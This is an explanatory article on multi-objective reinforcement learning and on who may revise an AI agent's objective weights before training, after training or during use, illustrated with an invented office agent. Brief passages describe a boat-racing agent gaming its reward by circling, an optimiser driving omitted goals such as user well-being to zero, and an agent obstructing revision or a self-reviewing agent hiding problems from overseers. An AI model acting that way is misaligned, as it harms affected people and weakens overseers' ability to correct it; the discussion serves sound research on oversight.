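# Adjusting the trade-offs among an AI agent's objectives after deployment: who chooses, and when

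## Objectives, weights and the Pareto front

An AI agent is a software system that pursues goals by taking actions, such as sending messages, editing files or steering a vehicle, with little step-by-step supervision. Most agents have several objectives that conflict with one another. A self-driving car should arrive quickly, use little energy and hurt nobody. An assistant with access to a company's files should finish its work without deleting or leaking anything. Someone therefore has to decide how much of one objective to give up for another. This may be the developer who trains the model, the deployer who puts it into service or the user who gives it tasks. The decision also affects third parties who don't use the agent. Whoever decides can do so before training, after training or while the agent is in use, and may want to revise the decision later if priorities or circumstances change.

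The vocabulary for such decisions comes largely from multi-objective reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and training adjusts the agent to collect more reward over time. Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps a separate reward for each objective instead of using a single one.

In *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) argued for applying this approach to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people want. They examined ethical, legal and safety-based frameworks for constraining AI and found that all of them require a decision-maker to consider several factors that may conflict. For example, keeping people safe may sometimes require breaking the law, as Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley noted in a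 later post on the Alignment Forum. The 2018 paper also showed that these frameworks can be written as utility functions, meaning rules that turn a set of scores into a single ranking. People who accept its argument can still disagree about which factors to include and how much each should count.

### The decision problem

The standard formal model is the multi-objective Markov decision process. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) defines it by six components. The first two are the set of states the world can be in and the set of actions the agent can take. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action, and a starting distribution gives the probability of each initial state. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less than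 earlier ones. Only the reward function differs from the single-objective case. At each step it returns a vector of *d* numbers, one per objective, with *d* at least 2.

A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions; formally, it gives a probability for each action in each state. An agent that follows a policy produces a sequence of reward vectors r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on. The vector return is their discounted sum, taken separately for each objective:

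v = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The value of the policy, V, is the average of this return over all possible random outcomes. With one objective, V is a single number, so any two policies can be ranked. When there are several objectives, one policy may score higher than another on the first and lower on the second, and the scores alone don't determine which is better overall.

A utility function *u* supplies the missing ranking by turning V into one number. The simplest kind is the weighted sum,

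u(V) = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + w_dV_d

where the weights are positive and add up to 1. Each weight fixes how much a unit of its objective contributes to the total. Even without a utility function some comparisons are easy. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it scores at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates make up the Pareto front, or trade-off frontier: whoever holds one of them can improve on one objective only by losing on another.

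### An office agent with five policies

Suppose a company runs an agent that handles correspondence, files and bookings. It has two objectives. Task completion is the share of assigned work that the agent finishes, and caution is the share of risky steps at which it asks first or takes a reversible route. Five policies are available, with these invented scores:

| Policy | Task completion | Caution | Weighted sum, 0.6 on the task |
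|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| E | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

Policy C dominates E because it scores higher on both objectives, so nobody who cares only about these two objectives has a reason to choose E. The other four policies form the Pareto front, and choosing among them requires a utility function. With a weight of 0.6 on the task and 0.4 on caution, policy B scores highest, at 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.75.

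A weight of 0.9 on the task would put A first, and a weight of 0.3 would put D first. A, B and D are therefore supported policies, policies on the front that come first under some weighted sum. Hayes and colleagues call the set of supported policies the convex hull. C is also on the front, but no weight puts it first, because it lies below the straight line from B to D. A company that expects to use only weighted sums can store A, B and D and discard the rest. Those three form a coverage set, which contains a best policy for every utility function under consideration. If the company might later use another kind of utility function, it may need C as well.

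The scores in the table are averages over many working days, so they don't show how much a policy varies from day to day. Suppose the company wants caution of at least 0.5. B passes on average, but it might score 0.9 on half the days and 0.3 on the other half, failing the requirement half the time. Hayes and colleagues distinguish two criteria. Scalarised expected returns averages the outcomes first and then applies the utility function, which suits someone who lives with the long-run average. Expected scalarised returns applies the utility function to each outcome and then averages the results, which suits a medical patient, who gets only one course of treatment. The two criteria always agree for a weighted sum, but they can favour different policies for thresholds and other non-linear rules.

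### What can change, and how

"Adjusting the trade-off" can refer to three quite different changes.

Changing the weights does not change the scores in the table, only the weighted totals. If the company raises the task weight from 0.6 to 0.9, A's total rises to 0.875 and B's to 0.825, so A overtakes B. Raising it only to 0.7 would leave B ahead and the agent's behaviour unchanged. The size of a change in weight is therefore a poor guide to the size of the change in behaviour.

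Adding an objective is a bigger change than adjusting the weights. Suppose the company decides that confidentiality should count. None of the five policies has a confidentiality score, so a weight on confidentiality has no effect until someone scores the policies on it. The new scores may change the Pareto front. If E scores 0.90 on confidentiality and C only 0.50, C no longer dominates E, and E becomes a candidate again. All five policies may also score badly, because nobody trained them with confidentiality in mind. Redefining an objective has similar effects. If "caution" now includes not opening files the agent has no need to read, the old scores don't measure caution under the new definition.

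A hard limit is a bound on one objective that a policy must meet however well it does on the others. Suppose the company requires average caution of at least 0.5. Policy A is then ruled out whatever the weights, and a weight of 0.9 on the task selects B. With weights alone, a policy could make up for low caution by finishing enough work.

There are three ways to change a deployed system's trade-offs. Retraining alters the model's internal parameters, which takes data, computing time and new testing. (Engineers also call these parameters "weights", but they are unrelated to the weights on objectives.) Switching to another stored policy requires no new training, provided that somebody trained and kept the alternatives beforehand. The third way is to give the same model different weights on its objectives, which works with a conditioned policy, a single trained model that takes the weights as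 an input and behaves accordingly. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe a language model of this type, which its builders tested on text summaries with three objectives.

A company can change a weight by any of these means. Adding a new objective usually requires retraining, because stored policies and conditioned models cover only the objectives their trainers separated out. A company can impose a hard limit by filtering stored policies, if at least one of them satisfies it. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) make the same distinctions in *Scalar reward is not enough*, which describes a "review and adjust" scheme for deployed agents. When an outcome conflicts with human preferences, the overseer selects another policy without retraining. When the agent has misjudged how well a policy does on some objective, it needs more training on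 its existing objectives. The system itself needs to change only when a new objective is discovered.

### The dispute over a single reward

Weights and Pareto fronts would be unnecessary if a single reward could replace several. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) come close to that position in *Reward is enough*. They hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of ...", where reward is a single number, or scalar. To minimise hunger, for example, a squirrel must be able to recognise nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead its rivals, so one simple goal requires many abilities. The paper's main evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a signal of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and in doing so acquired skills that earlier researchers had tried to build separately. Silver and colleagues discuss conflicting objectives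 only briefly, saying that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of them and that multi-objective learning is a specialised problem whose solution does not usually generalise. Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the paper, had been blunter in 2015. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley recall him telling them after a talk that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

Successful training yields B when the office agent's reward at every step is 0.6 times its progress on the task plus 0.4 times its caution. If 0.6 is the right weight and stays right, keeping the scores separate does not improve the agent's behaviour.

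The idea that a scalar reward can express every goal is an older claim, known as the reward hypothesis, which Silver and colleagues deliberately kept separate from their own. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) establishes exactly when it holds. The paper treats a goal as a ranking of possible histories, and of lotteries over histories, and proves that a scalar reward computed from the latest observation and action can reproduce the ranking if and only if the ranking satisfies five axioms. The first two are that it must be complete, so that any two options can be compared, and transitive. Independence requires that if one option beats another, mixing both with the same third option must not reverse the order. Continuity requires that for any good, middling and bad option, some gamble between the good and the bad is exactly as attractive as the middling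 one. The last axiom concerns time, and requires that putting the same event in front of two histories scales the difference between them by a factor that depends only on that event.

Some ordinary goals fail these conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that whoever accepts the reward hypothesis must give up goals whose values are incomparable or incommensurable. An employer has such a goal if they think finished work and a colleague's privacy can't be measured on a common scale. Goals with hard limits also fail, as Bowling and colleagues show with a small constructed environment. The office agent can illustrate the same point. Suppose the company wants as much finished work as possible, subject to average caution of at least 0.5. It then prefers B to A, because A breaks the limit. Now let the agent follow D on half of all days, chosen by coin toss. Combined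 with D, policy A averages 0.675 on the task and 0.575 on caution, while policy B averages 0.625 and 0.775. Both combinations respect the limit, so the company now prefers the one with A, which finishes more work. This reversal violates independence, so no scalar reward of the kind the theorem describes captures the company's goal. The theorem is compatible with concluding either that scalar reward is too narrow or that a limit on averages is a strange thing to want.

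*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) had shown that for some combinations of task and environment, no reward that depends only on the present state and action can express the task. In one of its cases, as Bowling and colleagues retell it, the task is only to act differently in two states, no matter which action goes with which. Such a reward can't express this task because it scores each action separately, and whether an action is right in one state depends on the action taken in the other.

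The 2021 reply to Silver and colleagues by Vamplew and colleagues cites limits of this sort, including the fact that no weighting will select certain policies on the front. Its objection about timing matters more for anyone who wants to adjust an agent after deployment. Someone must fix the 0.6 before training starts so that the office agent can receive its reward as a single number, and the agent then learns only about the total. If the company later prefers 0.3, the agent has to collect experience of the new reward and learn again, and it performs less well in the meantime. An agent that learned from the separate rewards can keep track of how policies do on each objective and switch almost at once.

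Hayes and colleagues add that fixing the weight early lets the wrong people decide. In their example of a water reservoir, an engineer who sets the penalty for a flood against the reward for electricity has to guess both what a government prefers and how the numbers will affect the agent's behaviour. They also cite two studies on controlling a wet clutch, a mechanical coupling that should engage quickly and smoothly. The first used a single reward and got acceptable results; the second compared several utility functions and found better policies. This is only one engineering problem, but it shows that a designer who stops at the first acceptable reward can miss a better policy.

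A defender of scalar reward can answer part of this by proposing that designers compute a non-linear utility outside the agent and give it to the agent as a scalar reward. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley consider the case where one objective must reach a threshold. A running total may pass the threshold and fall below it again, so the reward has to wait until the episode ends, which makes learning slow. In an environment with chance events, the agent must also observe its running total on each objective, because the best next action depends on those totals. Providing them restores most of the separate information about the objectives. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley concede that slow learning does not refute the hypothesis of Silver and colleagues, which does not address efficiency.

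Conditioned policies make the dispute even less clear-cut. During training, the weight varies, the agent observes it, and the reward is computed from its current value. The agent still maximises one number at every step, as Silver and colleagues would have it, but it can respond to a new weight without retraining. However, someone has to define the objectives separately and decide which weights to train on, which is most of what Silver and colleagues' critics were asking for.

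The case for scalar reward is therefore strong where the trade-off is settled, satisfies the axioms and will not change. Silver and colleagues say little about where the reward should come from or who may change it later. They present the emergence of general intelligence from reward as a conjecture, and do not guarantee how fast an agent would learn. Their critics accept that a scalar is enough for some abilities, such as imitation and the acquisition of knowledge. They also admit that learning from several rewards generally takes more computation, especially as the number of objectives grows, and that its algorithms are less mature. Someone must still choose a trade-off when the rewards are separate, because the agent needs a utility function or a person to rank its policies before it can act on one. But keeping the rewards separate lets people make that choice later, when they can see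 how the alternatives score, and make it again if they wish.

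## Choosing the trade-off before training, after training, or during use

Researchers in multi-objective optimisation, the search for good solutions under conflicting objectives, distinguish three times when a decision-maker can choose among the policies on the Pareto front. With an a priori method, the decision-maker states a preference before the search, which then looks for the solution that best satisfies it. An a posteriori method first produces a range of solutions from the front, and the decision-maker then picks one. With an interactive method, the decision-maker sees intermediate results and gives preferences during the search.

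The company with the office agent chooses a priori if it settles on a weight of 0.6 for the task and trains only policy B. It chooses a posteriori if it trains A, B, C and D and shows a manager their scores. One interactive method is NAUTILUS, which *ParetoChat* (2026) describes in its survey of earlier work. The search starts from a poor solution and moves towards the front while the decision-maker steers. Starting from policy E, the manager could first move to C, which improves both task completion and caution. At C the manager finds out that further gains in one objective lower the other. Moving on to B, for example, would raise task completion from 0.60 to 0.85 but lower caution from 0.75 to 0.60.

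A priori choice works only if the decision-maker already knows enough about the problem and can state their preferences accurately, as *Towards Fairness-Aware Multi-Objective Optimization* (2022) points out. *Direct Preference-Based Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization with Dueling Bandit* (2023) likens a priori choice to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers, and warns that preferences elicited in advance can lead to faulty decisions. A posteriori choice can give the decision-maker more data than they can handle, as *Interactive Reference Point-Based Guided Local Search for the Bi-objective Inventory Routing Problem* (2014) notes. Interactive choice avoids this overload but can be laborious. According to *ParetoChat*, it also depends on the decision-maker giving stable preferences, although interactive methods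 are most useful to people who are still finding out what they want.

In these methods the search usually ends before anyone uses the result. A deployed agent keeps running, so the choice can come up again.

### Six scenarios

Hayes and colleagues describe six scenarios that call for a multi-objective approach, two of which extend the choice into the period of use.

| Scenario | What training produces | When the choice falls | Who makes it | Example |
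|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known utility function | One policy | Before training | The user, whose preferences are already explicit | A wind-farm operator knows how much wear on the turbines extra power is worth |
| Unknown utility function | A coverage set | After training, once the missing information arrives | Whoever supplies the utility function | A wind farm's operators don't yet know how storms affect the life of turbine parts |
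| Decision support | A coverage set | After training | A person who compares the policies | A local council decides how to run a reservoir |
| Interactive decision support | One policy | During training | The user, by ranking sample solutions | A traveller can state a budget but can't put a number on comfort |
| Dynamic utility function | A coverage set, built up over time | During use, whenever preferences change | Whoever holds the preferences at the time | Successive governments revise their plans for buying military equipment |
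| Review and adjust | A coverage set, which reviews may alter | After training, and again at each review | The user or another overseer | A city finds high pollution near a school and makes it a separate objective |

The scenarios with an unknown utility function and with decision support require the same training, but they differ in whether anyone writes the utility function down. If the weights are the market prices of different commodities, the best stored policy can be calculated once the day's prices are known. A council that picks a reservoir policy leaves its utility function implicit in the choice, so if the available policies change, someone has to ask the council again.

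Hayes and colleagues note that a finite number of policies can cover the infinitely many possible weights, so a changing utility function does not require endless training. In the office agent's coverage set, policy D scores highest when the weight on the task is below about 0.44, B scores highest between there and 0.80, and A scores highest above 0.80.

Review and adjust allows for preferences that are both uncertain and changing, and a review can also lead to a new objective. In the traffic example, the planners start with a single pollution score for the whole city. They notice that the air is bad around a school only after looking at a map of the results, and they then split the objective in two. Vamplew and colleagues want such reviews at regular intervals as well as after incidents. They say the overseer can be a person, the AI system itself or another AI system.

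### The argument for leaving the choice open

The case for choosing late rests on four claims: designers do not know the right balance when they train the agent, using the agent reveals that balance, the balance is easy to change later, and the people who choose later are at least as fit to choose as the designers. If all four are true, fixing the trade-off before training has drawbacks and no benefits.

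Several papers support the claim that designers know too little to set the right trade-off in advance. Vamplew and colleagues point out that even philosophers disagree about ethics, and conclude that the people who specify rewards can't be expected to get them right on the first try. The effects of a weight are also hard to predict. Hayes and colleagues observe that doubling the reward for electricity does not simply double the power output. Serving many users adds a further difficulty. Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) argue in *Adaptive Alignment* that nobody can know a new user's preferences perfectly before the first interaction, however advanced the system.

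But a designer doesn't need to know the exact weight. A designer unsure whether the office agent's task weight should be 0.5 or 0.75 should train policy B either way. They could train the wrong policy if the plausible weights lie on both sides of a switching point, such as 0.80, or if they have left out an objective altogether. If the front had hundreds of policies instead of four, the switching points would be closer together, and a rough guess at the weight would be less likely to lead to the right policy.

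The pollution map shows how use can reveal a better balance, but it helped only because somebody drew it and looked at it. Users of the office agent notice a late booking at once, but they seldom notice when the agent opens a file it didn't need to read, and the person whose data is in the file may never find out. If the company adjusts the weight in response to complaints, it will mostly hear about slowness and raise the weight on the task. The agent's behavior doesn't change at 0.65, 0.70 or 0.75, but just above 0.80 it switches to policy A, and its caution falls from 0.60 to 0.20.

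This problem also arises in setting pay. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) cites a 1991 analysis by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom of teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores. Such teachers have reason to spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary may be better. By the same reasoning, frequently adjusting an agent in response to visible feedback may make it worse than not adjusting it at all.

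The difficulty remains when feedback is automated. Harland and colleagues propose an agent that reviews itself, using signals such as the user's facial expression to detect dissatisfaction and select another policy. They acknowledge that this correction comes after the misaligned behaviour and may not make up for the harm, so they suggest adding explanations and reparations. A correction based on the previous interaction also may not suit the next one, because users change their behaviour as they get to know the system. An agent that supervises itself may also obscure problems that an outside reviewer would have found.

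Changing the trade-off later is easy only if someone has already trained a suitable policy, and trainers can't prepare one for every user. The method in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) assigns each user to one of a limited number of policies, so some users may have to share. A single policy can instead take the objectives' weights as input, but *Spectral Souping* (2026) describes training for every possible set of weights as expensive and impractical for most applications.

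A conditioned policy may also accept a weight that it never properly learned to follow. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies one way this can happen. Hindsight relabelling is a training technique that replaces the weights requested during an episode with the trade-off the agent actually achieved. If a simulated hopping robot falls over within a few dozen steps, it achieves only a narrow range of trade-offs, whatever weights were requested. After relabelling, the policy therefore trains on only a narrow range of weights. An operator who later selects a weight outside that range has no good reason to expect the matching behaviour.

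Switching also has consequences outside the software. A government that changes its plans for military equipment may have to pay penalties on cancelled orders and retrain its personnel. Its forces may also be unbalanced until the new equipment arrives, and a submarine can take more than ten years to build. Hayes and colleagues therefore want a solution that finds the best policy for the new preferences and also manages the transition.

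Whether later choosers are at least as fit to decide depends on who they are. Vamplew and colleagues argue that engineers are mostly not ethicists or legal experts, and may not bear responsibility for the deployed system. That is a reason to give the decision to someone else, but that person may not be impartial. For example, a deployer who charges by the finished job gains when the agent asks fewer questions, while clients whose files it mishandles bear much of the loss. Commercial pressure can also hurt the firm that gives in to it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention research suggesting that a social network that pursues clicks may damage its users' long-term engagement. Developers sell products too, so an early choice is also subject to commercial pressure, but it is made before particular customers start complaining and particular deadlines approach.

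A choice that can still be changed is also harder for others to rely on. Suppose a supplier gives the office agent access to its files because the company promises average caution of at least 0.5. If the company can switch to policy A next month, the promise gives the supplier little assurance, and the supplier may refuse access or insist on monitoring. The company could keep its promise by fixing the limit and leaving the weights adjustable, which would still let it choose among B, C and D.

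The case for leaving a choice open is therefore much stronger for some trade-offs than for others. A user who prefers short answers to detailed ones sees the effect immediately, bears it personally and can switch back. Lowering the weight on confidentiality affects the people it protects, who often can't see what the agent does and have no say in the change.

### How often an incomplete objective needs revising

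Designers who omit an objective face a more serious problem than those who misjudge a weight. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses the problem of omitted objectives mathematically. In its example, the designer of a content recommendation system cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four scores. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the scores can add up to no more than 100 in the model. Well-being is extremely hard to measure and measuring diversity takes a lot of resources, so the designer tells the system to maximise only revenue and engagement.

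In an invented example, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and revenue and engagement at 1 each. These scores use up the limit exactly and give a utility of 16. If the system raises revenue and engagement equally, utility first rises to its maximum of 20, when all four scores are 5. The system continues because it can still improve its own objective. When revenue and engagement reach 7, diversity and well-being are down to 1 and utility is back at 16. The system stops when revenue and engagement are about 7.07 and diversity and well-being are zero. Utility is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

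The general model has any number of attributes that people care about, each with a lowest possible value. The agent's objective covers only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the agent's optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest value. If an omitted attribute were still above that value, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective, and score higher.

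This may not be a disaster, since an omitted attribute may be tolerable even at its lowest value. Their main theorem gives two conditions under which it is not: pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to be intolerable. Under these conditions, the agent eventually brings utility below any given level, whichever attributes the designer included and whatever algorithm the agent uses. Such cases typically involve diminishing returns, where each further gain in an attribute adds less utility per unit of resources, until it adds almost none.

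Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the human revise the objective. At fixed intervals, the human reviews everything that has happened so far and keeps the objective, replaces it or switches the agent off. Revision alone guarantees nothing, because in the worst case the agent gains a tiny amount on its objective by destroying a great deal of an omitted attribute before the next check, so the only safe course is to switch it off immediately. Revision comes with a guarantee only if the agent is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only when it uses the freed resources for its objective.

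With an efficient agent, the human should include the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the extra utility from a small increase in an attribute divided by the extra resources that increase uses. In the recommendation example, the sensitivity of a score *s* is 1/(2*s*). At the start, it is 1/2 for revenue and engagement and 1/14 for diversity and well-being, so the designer was right to begin with the first two. The designer should stop once all four scores reach 5, because every sensitivity is then 1/10.

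Around any state in which the most sensitive attributes stand out clearly, there is a region where whatever improves the chosen objective also improves real utility. The human has to revise the objective before the agent leaves that region. If the region extends a distance *r* in every direction and the agent changes the world at a speed of at most ε, the interval δ between revisions must satisfy

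δ ≤ r/ε

An agent that works twice as fast therefore needs revision twice as often. The region the proof guarantees also shrinks as the sensitivities approach one another, so an interval between revisions that is safe at first may later be too long.

This kind of revision produces steady improvement but doesn't necessarily reach the best possible state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it does if the agent also holds every omitted attribute constant between revisions and the human always pairs the most sensitive attribute with the least sensitive. They admit that keeping a large and unknown set of attributes constant is difficult. These results are theoretical and assume a lot about the human, who need not write a complete objective but must still observe the current state of well-being and know how much it matters at the moment. Well-being was left out of the objective because it was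 so hard to measure. The results also assume that the agent doesn't obstruct the revision.

Even successful revision takes work, because an agent whose trade-offs are easy to change may still be hard to monitor. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) relates the problem to what economists call agency costs, which include the cost of monitoring an agent and the losses when its behaviour departs from the goals of its principal, the person or firm it acts for.

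### Incomplete contracts and the right to decide

In the model, a single human does all the revising. With several parties, one of them must have the right to revise, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield turn to the economics and law of contracts for guidance. A complete contract would state what a worker receives for every action in every possible situation. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes effort and courts can't verify every fact. Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons. For instance, OpenAI rewarded an agent in a boat-racing game for scoring points, and the agent scored them by driving in circles without finishing the race.

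Parties to a contract sometimes deliberately leave a question open because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate. An AI developer who releases an agent with a provisional objective does much the same. The developer has to weigh the benefit of an early release against the harm the agent may do before better information is available.

Someone must then have authority over the cases that the contract doesn't cover. A central result in the economic literature is that the parties together gain most when this authority goes to the one whose decisions outside the contract affect their joint profit more. For the office agent, this favours the company over the developer if the company's decisions about access and supervision affect that profit more than the developer's continuing work on the model. The criterion counts only the contracting parties' gains, so it leaves out the harm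 to a client whose data the agent leaks.

Having the right to decide is also different from being able to use it. Economists call the right formal authority and the ability real authority. An overseer who sees only what the agent reports has formal authority but little real authority. Vamplew and colleagues give an example in which even a well-informed overseer would be too slow. A parrot gets loose in an automated factory, and the AI system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against human safety, damage to products and lost production. If the system can't reach a responsible person, it may shut the factory down. If the parrot flies into the production line, there is no time for a safe shutdown, so the system has to act at once and people review its action afterwards.

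In the economic models, giving the overseer more information does not always help. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997) showed that an agent has less reason to investigate a problem when a well-informed principal may overrule the agent. A principal who stays uninformed credibly commits not to intervene, and may get better work as a result. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that designers of very capable AI systems may face a similar tension between informing human overseers and preserving the system's performance.

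The analogy with contracts is limited because human workers have interests of their own, which economists design contracts around, while an AI agent has, in principle, only the goal its designer sets. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) likewise says that an AI agent has no inherent values, so its objectives diverge from its principal's because nobody can specify them completely and correctly. The difference between workers and AI agents is smaller once training has begun, because the agent then pursues its stated reward while people want what they meant by it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield expect conflicts of interest wherever the two differ.

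Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attach more importance to the unwritten part of human contracts. Suppose a worker is paid for each box carried across a room, and a vase stands in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around it, knowing that breaking it could mean a bill, dismissal, a bad reputation or shame. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase. Penalties such as fines and lost reputation are hard to apply to software, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose that AI systems learn to predict which actions a community would judge wrongful and count them as costs. A fixed rule against breaking things would not be enough, since the boxes might contain medical equipment that patients need urgently enough to justify breaking the vase. Without this ability to predict, an agent pursues its stated reward even where the reward leaves out something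 that matters, until someone revises it. A company that plans to correct its agent later therefore has to check on it more often than on an employee.

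## Agents that carry many policies, and how one is picked

An agent can change its trade-off without retraining only if its trainers have prepared for the change. They can train several policies and store them, or train one network that takes the objectives' weights as an input. Either way, a person or a program has to pick the policy the agent follows.

### Building a coverage set

Anyone who trains a stored collection of policies must choose which weights to train on. There are infinitely many, and an evenly spaced grid wastes effort wherever neighbouring weights lead to the same policy. Optimistic linear support avoids most of this waste. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes it as an outer-loop approach, in which an ordinary single-objective algorithm trains a policy for one set of weights and a loop around it chooses which weights to try next.

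The loop relies on corner weights, which are the weights at which the best stored policy changes. With two objectives, each policy's weighted total is a straight line when plotted against the weight on the first. The highest of these lines at each weight shows the best total that the stored policies can reach, and together these highest parts form a bent line with its corners at the corner weights. The best total that any policy could reach also forms a line that can only bend upwards, so the gap between the two is always largest at a corner or at an end. *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023) presents an algorithm that therefore needs to train only on a finite set of corner weights and completes the coverage set in a finite number of rounds.

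*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) sets out the procedure for neural networks:

1. Put the extreme weights, which give everything to one objective, at the head of a queue.
2. Take the weight with the highest priority and train a policy on it.
3. If the new policy improves on the stored ones, store it and delete the corner weights it makes obsolete.
4. Calculate the new corner weights and give each a priority according to how much improvement might still be possible there.
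5. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty.

For the office agent, the loop takes five training runs:

| Run | Weight on the task | Best policy at that weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A | Store A |
| 2 | 0 | D | Store D; new corner at 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.58 | B | Store B; new corners at 0.44 and 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.44 | B and D tie | No improvement |
| 5 | 0.80 | A and B tie | No improvement; the queue is empty |

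At the first corner, A and D both total 0.63. The first two runs showed that no policy scores above 0.95 on either objective, so a new policy could gain at most 0.32 there. After the third run, by the same reasoning, a new policy could gain at most 0.08 at the 0.44 corner and 0.05 at the 0.80 corner, so the loop tries 0.44 first. It never stores C, because C doesn't have the highest weighted sum under any weights.

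All of this assumes that each run finds the best policy for its weight. Suppose the third run gets stuck on E, which totals 0.61 at that corner. That is no improvement over A and D, so the loop stops without finding B. Neural networks do get stuck, and *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which uses deep Q-learning, says that nobody can give an upper bound on how far that method's result falls short of the true coverage set. Each run can at least start from an earlier policy, which greatly reduces the experience an agent needs when the new weights resemble earlier ones, according to *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014).

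### One network for all weights

Building a full set of policies in advance takes time, and the weights may change before it is ready. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2019) studies an agent that must keep working and learning while its weights change. The agent's conditioned network takes its observation and the current weights **w**, and outputs a vector **Q**(s, a; **w**) for each action *a* in state *s*. The vector estimates how much reward the agent will collect on each objective if it takes that action now and follows the policy for **w** afterwards. The agent picks the action with the highest weighted sum, **w** · **Q**(s, a; **w**).

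The weights appear twice because the value of an action depends on what the agent does next. If the office agent opens an unfamiliar file, the effect on its caution score depends on whether it will ask before editing it, and that depends on the weights. Abels and colleagues tried a simpler design that learns the best achievable value for each objective separately and adds up the results. It did badly because each value is accurate only if the agent pursues that objective alone from then on.

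A network trained only on the current objective weights tends to forget what it learned for earlier ones. Abels and colleagues therefore train it on each stored experience twice, once with the current weights and once with weights drawn at random from the earlier ones.

Such agents learn from a replay buffer, a store of past steps that normally discards the oldest first. After a long period under one set of weights, the buffer holds little that would help the agent learn for a different set. Diverse experience replay adds a second buffer, which stores whole episodes because a reward may come many steps after the action that led to it. An episode that leaves the first buffer enters the second only if its returns differ enough from those already there.

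The test environment, Minecart, is a small game that the agent sees as an image. A cart drives from a base to five mines, digs up two kinds of ore and brings them back to sell. The three objectives are the amounts of each ore sold and the fuel used, and the weights represent prices. The default version has seven regions of weights, each with its own best policy. When fuel is expensive enough, the best policy is to collect nothing.

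Abels and colleagues compared the conditioned network with a growing set of stored networks and with a single network that always retrains on the current weights. In one scenario the weights jumped every 50,000 steps, and in the other they drifted to a new target over ten episodes. The table gives the average regret per episode, meaning the shortfall from the best possible weighted total, when all three used diverse replay:

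| Method | Jumps, whole run | Jumps, last 250,000 steps | Drift, whole run | Drift, last 250,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioned network | 0.180 | 0.068 | 0.219 | 0.064 |
| Stored networks | 0.191 | 0.063 | 0.746 | 0.709 |
| Single retrained network | 0.285 | 0.207 | 0.430 | 0.319 |

When the weights jumped only rarely, the stored networks eventually performed as well as the conditioned network, but took longer to get there. Keeping a store gave worse results than not keeping one if the weights drifted constantly. No stored network then trained on one set of weights long enough to estimate its policy's value accurately, so the method kept old policies with inflated estimates and discarded better new ones. A store of policies therefore suits cases where the weights change rarely or where trainers can finish the collection before deployment.

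### Covering the gaps in a front

Stored collections become harder to build as the number of objectives grows. In *Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) first train a handful of policies on fixed weights. They then look for sparse stretches of the front and extend it from the policies there. Each extension improves one objective while keeping every other objective at or above a set fraction of its last value; 90% worked best of the three fractions they tried. If the office agent were trained to finish as much work as possible while keeping caution at 0.7 or above, this would lead to C, which the outer loop misses. Their agent would still never use C, because it picks the stored policy with the highest weighted sum.

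They measured coverage by hypervolume, the size of the region of possible scores that the stored policies dominate, relative to a fixed reference point. Their method had the highest hypervolume on all ten benchmarks. It also had the highest expected utility, the weighted total score averaged over many sets of weights, on nine. On the tenth, Minecart, a method based on corner weights averaged 0.229 to their 0.212, but the spread between runs was larger than this difference.

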